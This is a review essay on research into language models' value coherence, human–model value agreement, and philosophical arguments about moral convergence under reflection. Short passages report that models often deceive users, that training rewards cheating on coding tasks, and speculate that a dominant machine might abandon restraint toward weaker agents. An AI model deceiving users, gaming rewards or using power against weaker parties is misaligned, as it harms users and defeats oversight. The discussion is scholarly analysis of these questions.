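If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For the statement that a country relaxes its censorship of newspapers, for example, a weaker version might lift the ban on one paper and a stronger one might end censorship altogether. The models compared all seven versions, including the original, with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a statement if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

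The average pass rate across 16 model settings was 59.5 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, but every version of GPT-5.4 did better when it reasoned before answering.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning (%) | Pass rate with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Standard | 41.3 | 58.6 |

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time.

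This conflicts with the earlier findings less than it seems to. A model fails the whole ladder if any one of the six steps goes the wrong way, so if the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that only about 8 per cent of steps did. A model can make these mistakes between neighbouring rungs and still rank very different outcomes consistently. A model also passes if it ignores the ladder and always gives the same answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but on average its choices hardly changed from one rung to the next. Pass rates were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree too.

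Even a coherent ranking of preferences might not guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences, including whose lives they would rather save. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes chose the text written for the outcome the model preferred 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

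Texts the models wrote after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with texts written without one, so the models could have done better work. Promising to fund a harmful cause made the texts worse than promising nothing. So some consequences affected the models' work, but their ranking of whose lives to save did not. If a value is something a learner acts to bring about, this ranking is poor evidence of the models' values.

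In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values by making 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. The models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Most were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models had fewer circular preferences about which questions to answer, so capability may be linked to coherence when coherence is measured by circular preferences, even though it is not when measured by ladders.

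### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

A model's preferences about parrots and lives saved are weak evidence of how it would handle everyday problems. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit for *Knowing But Not Doing*. In one, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old will visit his father's new girlfriend, who has a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The possible responses include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, and concentrating on the boy's enjoyment.

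Each response expressed one of ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, which gave it a profile of ten numbers. They tested five American and five Chinese models, and every pair of profiles had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the average human profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile.

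Averaging explains how this can happen. Treat each person's profile as a shared pattern plus individual differences. If these vary by the same amount, two people's profiles will correlate at about 0.5. In the average of 47 people, the individual differences mostly cancel out, and the variance they add falls to 1/47 of its original size. The average then correlates with the shared pattern at

√[1 / (1 + 1/47)] ≈ 0.99

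A model that had learned only the shared pattern would match people in general almost perfectly and many individuals badly.

Some of the variation between people is noise, so the comparison with models exaggerates how much people's values differ. Each person answered about 107 questions, whereas most models answered 15,000, each in five wordings. When people saw the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time.

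Comparing value profiles may exaggerate how much the models agree. Two models with identical profiles could choose benevolence equally often but in different dilemmas. Some responses are also better advice than others. If the responses that expressed power were usually bad advice, any sensible adviser would score low on power, whatever its values.

The researchers also gave models and people a standard questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to each of 40 people described. The values people reported correlated with those they chose in the dilemmas at only 0.41, and for models the correlation was 0.32. With only ten values to compare, that difference means little, but the link looks weak for both. A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to the advice a model will give. The mismatch does not make either group hypocritical, because someone who cares a lot about adventure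 might still advise a stranger to keep a steady job.

### The same order but stronger preferences

A much larger comparison in September 2026 seemed to contradict the close match between models and the average person. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 106 models and about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey on the same ten values, then measured each model's distance from the average person. The mean distance was 0.984 for 12 leading closed models and 0.752 for a group of open ones, against a human baseline of 0.527. Gemini 2.5 Pro was farthest, at 1.505, though a few small models were closer than the baseline.

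The two results are compatible because the strength of preferences affects distance but not correlation. The table shows a made-up example with three values.

| | Benevolence | Independence | Power | Correlation with average | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | – |
| One individual | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

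The model ranks the values exactly as the average person does, but exaggerates the differences between them. The individual ranks them differently but gives them scores much closer to the average person's. Huang and colleagues saw signs of this exaggeration in their data, where the models had more extreme scores than people despite the near-perfect correlation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues say the models cluster at a "socially endorsed extreme". They suggest that training amplifies the values that people present most favourably. Most of the leading models were closest to the smallest of five groups, which made up about 10 per cent of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and independence.

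The two studies still disagree about what the models value. Stimulation, the desire for novelty and excitement, ranked first in nine of the 12 closed models, but most models scored low on it in Huang and colleagues' questionnaire. Huang and colleagues' models also gave power a low priority, even though the nearest human group scores high on it. At least one of the two methods must therefore mismeasure some values.

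The models' answers also varied little. In 11 of 21 representative models, they varied less than those of any national group. But this need not reflect strong convictions, because a model that is bad at varying its answers will give more uniform answers than a national population, whatever its values. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce a specified mixture of answers, scoring the error from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The error was 0.203 for a base model, which has only been pretrained, and 0.540 for its instruction-tuned version.

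### Where models disagree

Models agree less when they have to choose between two reasonable values. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

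The researchers designed these requests to provoke disagreement, so the total doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. It does show that models with similar average profiles can still choose differently in particular cases. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) also found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people in the moral foundations they relied on. These differences grew as models became more capable, the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues found for utilities.

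Agreement also depends on what models are free to do. In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between two models' preferences was 0.79 for types of question but 0.5 to 0.6 for types of paid work. When the models could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they also had web access and could run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 made mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

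Where people disagree, there may be no single human answer for a model to match. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with a panel of 23 experts. The model largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another, for example that AI tutors should treat errors as chances to learn. It differed from them mainly on topics that divided them, such as whether a tutor should offer emotional support. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a model with a definite view on a divisive topic will always disagree with someone.

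### Why do the models agree?

The models all learned from human writing, much of it probably the same, so pretraining can make them agree. Yu and colleagues found that models distinguish the moral foundations before post-training, so pretraining can supply at least the concepts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining also affects values and can make them differ between models. Reward models score possible answers during post-training, in place of human raters. Those built on Meta's Llama differed from those built on Google's Gemma in the weight they gave to agency (pursuing one's own goals) and communion (caring about bonds with others). Training on enough human preferences could narrow the gap.

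In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied how training makes answers alike, though they looked at wording and ideas, not values. They trained a base model on 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y", then tested it on other topics. For most of these, it strongly favoured one image, such as a river for time. Adding a single example with the favoured image made that image much more common. But after a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still usually called time a river. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven copies of that example. Post-training mostly revealed and amplified preferences that the model already had.

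If values worked the same way, pretraining would give models a common set of values, and post-training would make a few of them dominant. This would explain why models are so uniform only if companies favoured similar values. But post-training does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between a person's preferences and the norms of their culture. Instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen more likely to follow the person's preferences, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the cultural norms. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) showed that different training algorithms can produce different values even with the same preference data.

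Post-training may also make models more alike without making them more human-like. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Across generations of Qwen, the base models became more human-like, but the gap between them and the post-trained versions widened. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models' values more concentrated, moving them towards human values in Qwen but away from them in early versions of Llama.

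A comparison in *Incoherent Values?* suggests that post-training also makes preferences more coherent. The base version of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, passed the ladder test 10.1 per cent of the time, while the post-trained version, without reasoning, passed 79.5 per cent. Some of the gap may come from a difference in method, because the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer, which can reveal tiny dips that an "A" or "B" would hide.

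The close match between American and Chinese models makes it unlikely that one company or country is responsible for the agreement. The language of the questionnaire also made little difference, as each of Huang and colleagues' ten models gave similar answers in English and Chinese, with correlations of 0.954 to 0.991. But this compares each model with itself. A stronger test would compare a model trained only on Chinese text with one trained only on English text. Even that would not show whether morality has a core that any mind would find, because both models would still learn from people.

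Models may also agree because they have learned from one another. Developers sometimes train new models on the answers of older ones, and text written by models is now common on the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that even recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on model-written text. A value that seems to come from pretraining on human writing could therefore come from another company's post-training. The paper treats OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, as relatively free of this problem, but that model is far less capable than the ones whose agreement needs explaining.

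## Would reflection bring different minds to the same values?

People revise their values as they learn more and think harder, and a capable machine might do the same. So even if today's models agree only because they learned from the same writing and from one another, minds that start with very different values might still reach the same values after enough reflection. Many people who expect this convergence also believe moral questions have right answers, but that is a separate claim.

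Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. It could be true even if reflective minds never agreed. There is a fact about whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but no amount of thought will lead historians to agree on it. Moral facts might be out of reach in the same way, at least for some minds. Reflective minds could also agree even if there were no moral facts, for instance because they shared the same instincts. Patrick Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that if other causes can explain moral agreement, agreement alone does not support realism.

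Some writers don't separate moral realism from the claim that values would converge. Hassan lists 13 philosophers who have argued that realism is false if some moral disagreements are intractable, though Sarah McGrath denies that this follows. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) uses "moral realism" to mean the prediction that even very different values would become similar as minds came to understand the world better. Researchers could in principle test that prediction, but confirming it would not settle whether moral realism in the philosophers' sense is true.

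### What fully rational agents would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that there are moral facts only if fully rational agents would agree about what to want. On his account, an outcome is desirable only if every such agent would want it. A fully rational agent knows all the relevant facts, imagines each outcome vividly, reasons without mistakes and has desires that fit together. If agents like this still wanted different things, Smith thought, their desires would be too arbitrary to give anyone a reason to act. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains why the agreement has to include every possible agent, not just actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident, since they could have wanted something else.

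Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to make people agree and had helped settle disputes that once looked hopeless. Derek Parfit had expressed a more cautious hope in 1984. He thought religion had held back moral reasoning and ethics without religion was still very young, so it was too early to say whether everyone would eventually agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

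Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that much past agreement came about for the wrong reasons. People have won moral arguments with bad logic, against opponents in no position to object, or among listeners who already shared their vocabulary and upbringing. Smith would need cases where facts and logic brought radically different cultures into agreement. Smith also agrees with Parfit about religion, so it is hard for him to count the agreement that religion produced as evidence of what reason can do.

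Sobel also asks how much rational agents would have to agree on. Someone can prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla without making a mistake. Smith can allow for this by treating the preference as part of the person's circumstances, since a chocolate lover can accept that people who prefer vanilla should order vanilla. But someone who opposes cruelty does not want to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Sobel calls this kind of preference an ideal and the ice cream kind a taste. For Smith to be right, rational agents would have to share all their ideals and agree about which preferences are tastes.

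Smith now calls his 1994 argument for agreement a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modeled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises and finds reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. To decide which of them is fully rational, we would have to know whose premises were credible. We cannot check the premises against the moral facts, because Smith wanted to use the agreement of rational agents to show that there are moral facts. Parfit's condition about distorting influences raises a similar problem, since a utilitarian and a contractualist may disagree about which influences distort.

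Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, feeds well on its host. Smith thinks that a good agent does what it has reason to do, and would still do so if its circumstances were different. But its later desires may conflict with its present ones, and other agents may get in its way. Every agent would be more secure if all of them wanted to help one another keep their abilities and did not want to interfere. Smith concludes that these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all ideal agents share them.

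This is a much smaller agreement than the one Smith defended in 1994, because ideal agents can want anything beyond helping and not interfering. The argument also leaves open how to weigh helping against not interfering. Smith suggests that people could settle this partly through social rules, which could differ from place to place.

The argument has a gap, however, because most of an agent's security comes from other agents' restraint, and its own restraint adds little. A selfish agent surrounded by helpful ones would be at least as safe as they are, and a powerful agent could protect itself by force. Smith replies that success based on force is fragile, because the agent would fail wherever it was not the strongest. That may not matter to a machine that expects to remain the strongest, and such a machine might also see no reason to care about being an ideal agent.

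### The ideally coherent eccentric

Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For instance, nearly everyone thinks that parents have reason to care for their children, and ancestors who felt this way left more descendants. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street argues that realists must explain how this influence relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths, but Street's simpler explanation is that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not parents ought to do so.

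Some realists respond that evolution only had to make us intelligent, and that we then discovered moral truths by thinking, as we did in mathematics. Street replies that when we reflect, we judge some of our values by others, and evolution has influenced them all. A model trained on human writing would likewise judge some of its values by others, all influenced by ours, so its agreement with us after reflection would not be independent evidence that we are right.

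In 2009 Street defended what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people with bizarre or monstrous values who have made no mistake of fact or logic. One example is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and whose other values fit that aim. Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, so this Caligula would have reason to torture, though the rest of us could still have excellent reasons to stop him.

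"In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" takes its title from Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) describes one reading of the case, in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that Tuesday. Smith's new theory would count this conflict between his earlier and later selves as a fault, since the earlier self interferes with what the later one wants. But Caligula could want the same thing all his life, so Smith can object only to what he does to other people.

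A less extreme case is also a problem for the 1994 theory. Gilbert Harman imagined a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his own organisation. Smith required all fully rational people to agree, so even one who was like this criminal would give us grounds to doubt that there are any moral facts, as *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that we can take our moral commitments seriously without expecting all rational agents to share them.

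Street's Caligula is a counterexample only to the claim that every rational mind would agree on values. Her argument, like the orthogonality thesis, is about what is possible, so most reflective minds might still reach similar values.

### Paperclips and staples

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended this weaker kind of claim in March 2024, in a post for the Effective Altruism Forum's Draft Amnesty Week, an event for unfinished writing. His *convergent morality thesis* holds that a non-tiny fraction of possible minds, including ours, would come to want roughly the same things after ideal reflection. He put the probability at around 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years earlier, and said the figure was not robust.

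Cotton-Barratt's main evidence comes from people. When we change our minds after reflecting, we can often give reasons that would have persuaded our former selves. We also tend to move towards the views of people who have thought long and hard about a question, more so in ethics than in matters of beauty. He infers that reflection leads at least some minds to converge, and he doubts that this effect is limited to humans.

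He also describes a case that counts against his view. Suppose one society values paperclips above everything else and another values staples. Both might forbid theft, but only because protecting property lets a society produce more of whatever it wants. An observer who compared their laws might conclude that they had the same morality, even though no amount of reflection on the usefulness of property would lead the paperclip society to value staples.

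Human morality might be like this, with some rules that any society needs and final aims that are peculiar to humans. Cotton-Barratt thinks that much of our morality developed because it helped to produce more humans, but that we have since outgrown that purpose. If so, he gives a 40 per cent chance that people's values would differ significantly after full reflection, a 15 per cent chance that people would agree for reasons peculiar to humans, and a 45 per cent chance that they would agree on values that some aliens would share.

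The rest of Cotton-Barratt's 75 per cent presumably comes from *acausal trade*, in which minds that can never communicate might each work out what the others would do in return for cooperation, then act as if they had all struck a bargain. One commenter objected that this is not convergence, because minds need a bargain only when they want different things. Cotton-Barratt replied that the distinction between bargaining and convergence may not be so clear, since considering what many others want might change a mind's own values. If the commenter is right, Cotton-Barratt's confidence in convergence should be closer to 45 per cent.

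In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also ask separately how far people's moral views will converge and, if they converge only partly, how much groups with different views could achieve by trading with one another. A change in the balance of power would help to show whether two groups have converged or only compromised. If the paperclip makers and staple makers agree to split the world's wire equally, each society still wants all of it. If the staple makers then lost any means of resisting, the paperclip makers would have no further reason to keep the deal. But if the paperclip makers had come to value staples, they would go on making them.

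Another commenter questioned the evidence from people. Humans start with many of the same moral assumptions and ways of arguing, which might produce some agreement but not enough for convergence. People also tend to conform to those around them, which would not lead them to agree with a society they had never met.

### Have language models found the good?

If the structure of the world led a wide range of minds to the same values on reflection, goodness might be a natural abstraction. In *Dialogue* (2026), David Dalrymple (known as davidad) and Gabriel Alfour debated whether language models have already found this abstraction. Dalrymple is a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, and Alfour runs projects that aim to slow AI progress.

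According to davidad, models suddenly went from mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. He accepts that AlphaZero shows strategic skill can develop without any moral understanding. But he thinks that the most efficient way to build a capable general system involves learning almost every human concept and then correcting those concepts until they fit together better, and that this process leads to *good*.

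Alfour thinks nobody, human or machine, has found such an abstraction. He thinks our moral intuitions and theories work only close to ordinary experience. If someone had discovered what goodness is, we should be able to say which of two constitutions is better, or what someone with power over everyone else ought to do. The conversation gave him some support. When davidad said that abortion has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks, Alfour immediately disagreed.

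Disagreement about morality does not prove that moral questions have no right answers. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss how expert physicists still disagree about reconciling quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet few people conclude that there are no laws of physics. Responding to a similar comparison with calculus, Alfour said that if morality were like computing integrals, we would already have whole classes of moral problems that everyone knew how to solve. But davidad pointed out that mathematicians found the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Those mathematicians could check their answers, though, and it is not clear what would count as checking a moral one.

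Alfour and davidad agree that models often deceive their users. In davidad's view, this shows only that the models apply what they have learned unreliably, as a student who understands calculus may still make mistakes in an exam. He blames hostile instructions from developers and training that rewards cheating on programming tasks. Alfour thinks the deception is a reason not to trust the models with more power. A reader of the dialogue added that a model might know what *good* means and not care, which would make even a complete discovery of its meaning less reassuring.

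Most of davidad's confidence comes from talking to models. He believes people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, while question-and-answer tests do not capture its understanding of goodness at all. Alfour objects that long conversations change the user. He argues that a model adapts to its user's vocabulary and way of thinking, and that users who don't find its answers meaningful stop talking to it. Those who remain are likely to find that it shares their deepest convictions. Alfour had expected davidad to be persuaded in this way. Even davidad says he would have avoided language models if his only concern had been protecting his own judgement.

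He also cites emergent misalignment as evidence that models can generalise moral concepts, towards good behaviour as well as bad. Alfour gives this almost no weight. Models could also have learned from human writing to connect different kinds of harm, whether or not other minds would connect them.

His theory also depends on human writing. He thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to design rewards that would lead a network to goodness from random starting weights, whereas a model that has read all of human literature starts close enough to get there by reflection. This makes his optimism about language models more plausible, but it weakens the claim that the abstraction is natural, because few possible learners would begin with our books. He argues separately that goodness does not depend on human minds, identifying it with a policy that minds in many possible worlds would settle on without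 communicating, because it leaves all of them better off. This seems very similar to the acausal bargain that Cotton-Barratt's commenter refused to call convergence.

### Predictions that would separate the two views

davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Alfour would count it as progress if people solved some lasting disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prisons, and experts accepted a clear account of what morality consists of. He adds that the solutions must not spread through mass delusion caused by language models. By 2032, most people may have spent years asking similar models for advice, so growing agreement could simply mean that the models had persuaded them.

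A better test would compare learners that had not influenced one another. Researchers could train several models, each on writings from a different moral tradition, excluding text written by other models. They could then ask each model about unfamiliar cases, such as how creatures that live on sunlight should share a ledge, and ask again after it had reflected alone. The models' verdicts should move closer together if goodness is a natural abstraction, but stay near the views they were trained on or drift apart if Alfour is right.

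The models might also agree more after reflection because it makes them all more cautious or conventional. Sobel's distinction between ideals and tastes suggests a way to check. Suppose two models agree on 60 of 100 moral cases before reflecting and on 80 afterwards. If their agreement about tastes, such as those in ice cream and music, rises just as much, they have probably become more alike in general, and the result shows little about morality.

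Comparing models' verdicts on specific cases would be more informative than comparing their broad values. One reader of the dialogue suspects that models call good whatever view is dominant in the language they are using, and reports that early versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, moralised more about drug use when responding in Russian. The models that Huang and colleagues tested showed no such split on a values questionnaire, but two models could both rate benevolence highly and still disagree about whether lecturing a drug user is kind.

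If agents that had never read human text came to share our values through reflection, and kept those values when dealing with creatures too weak to bargain with them, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence.
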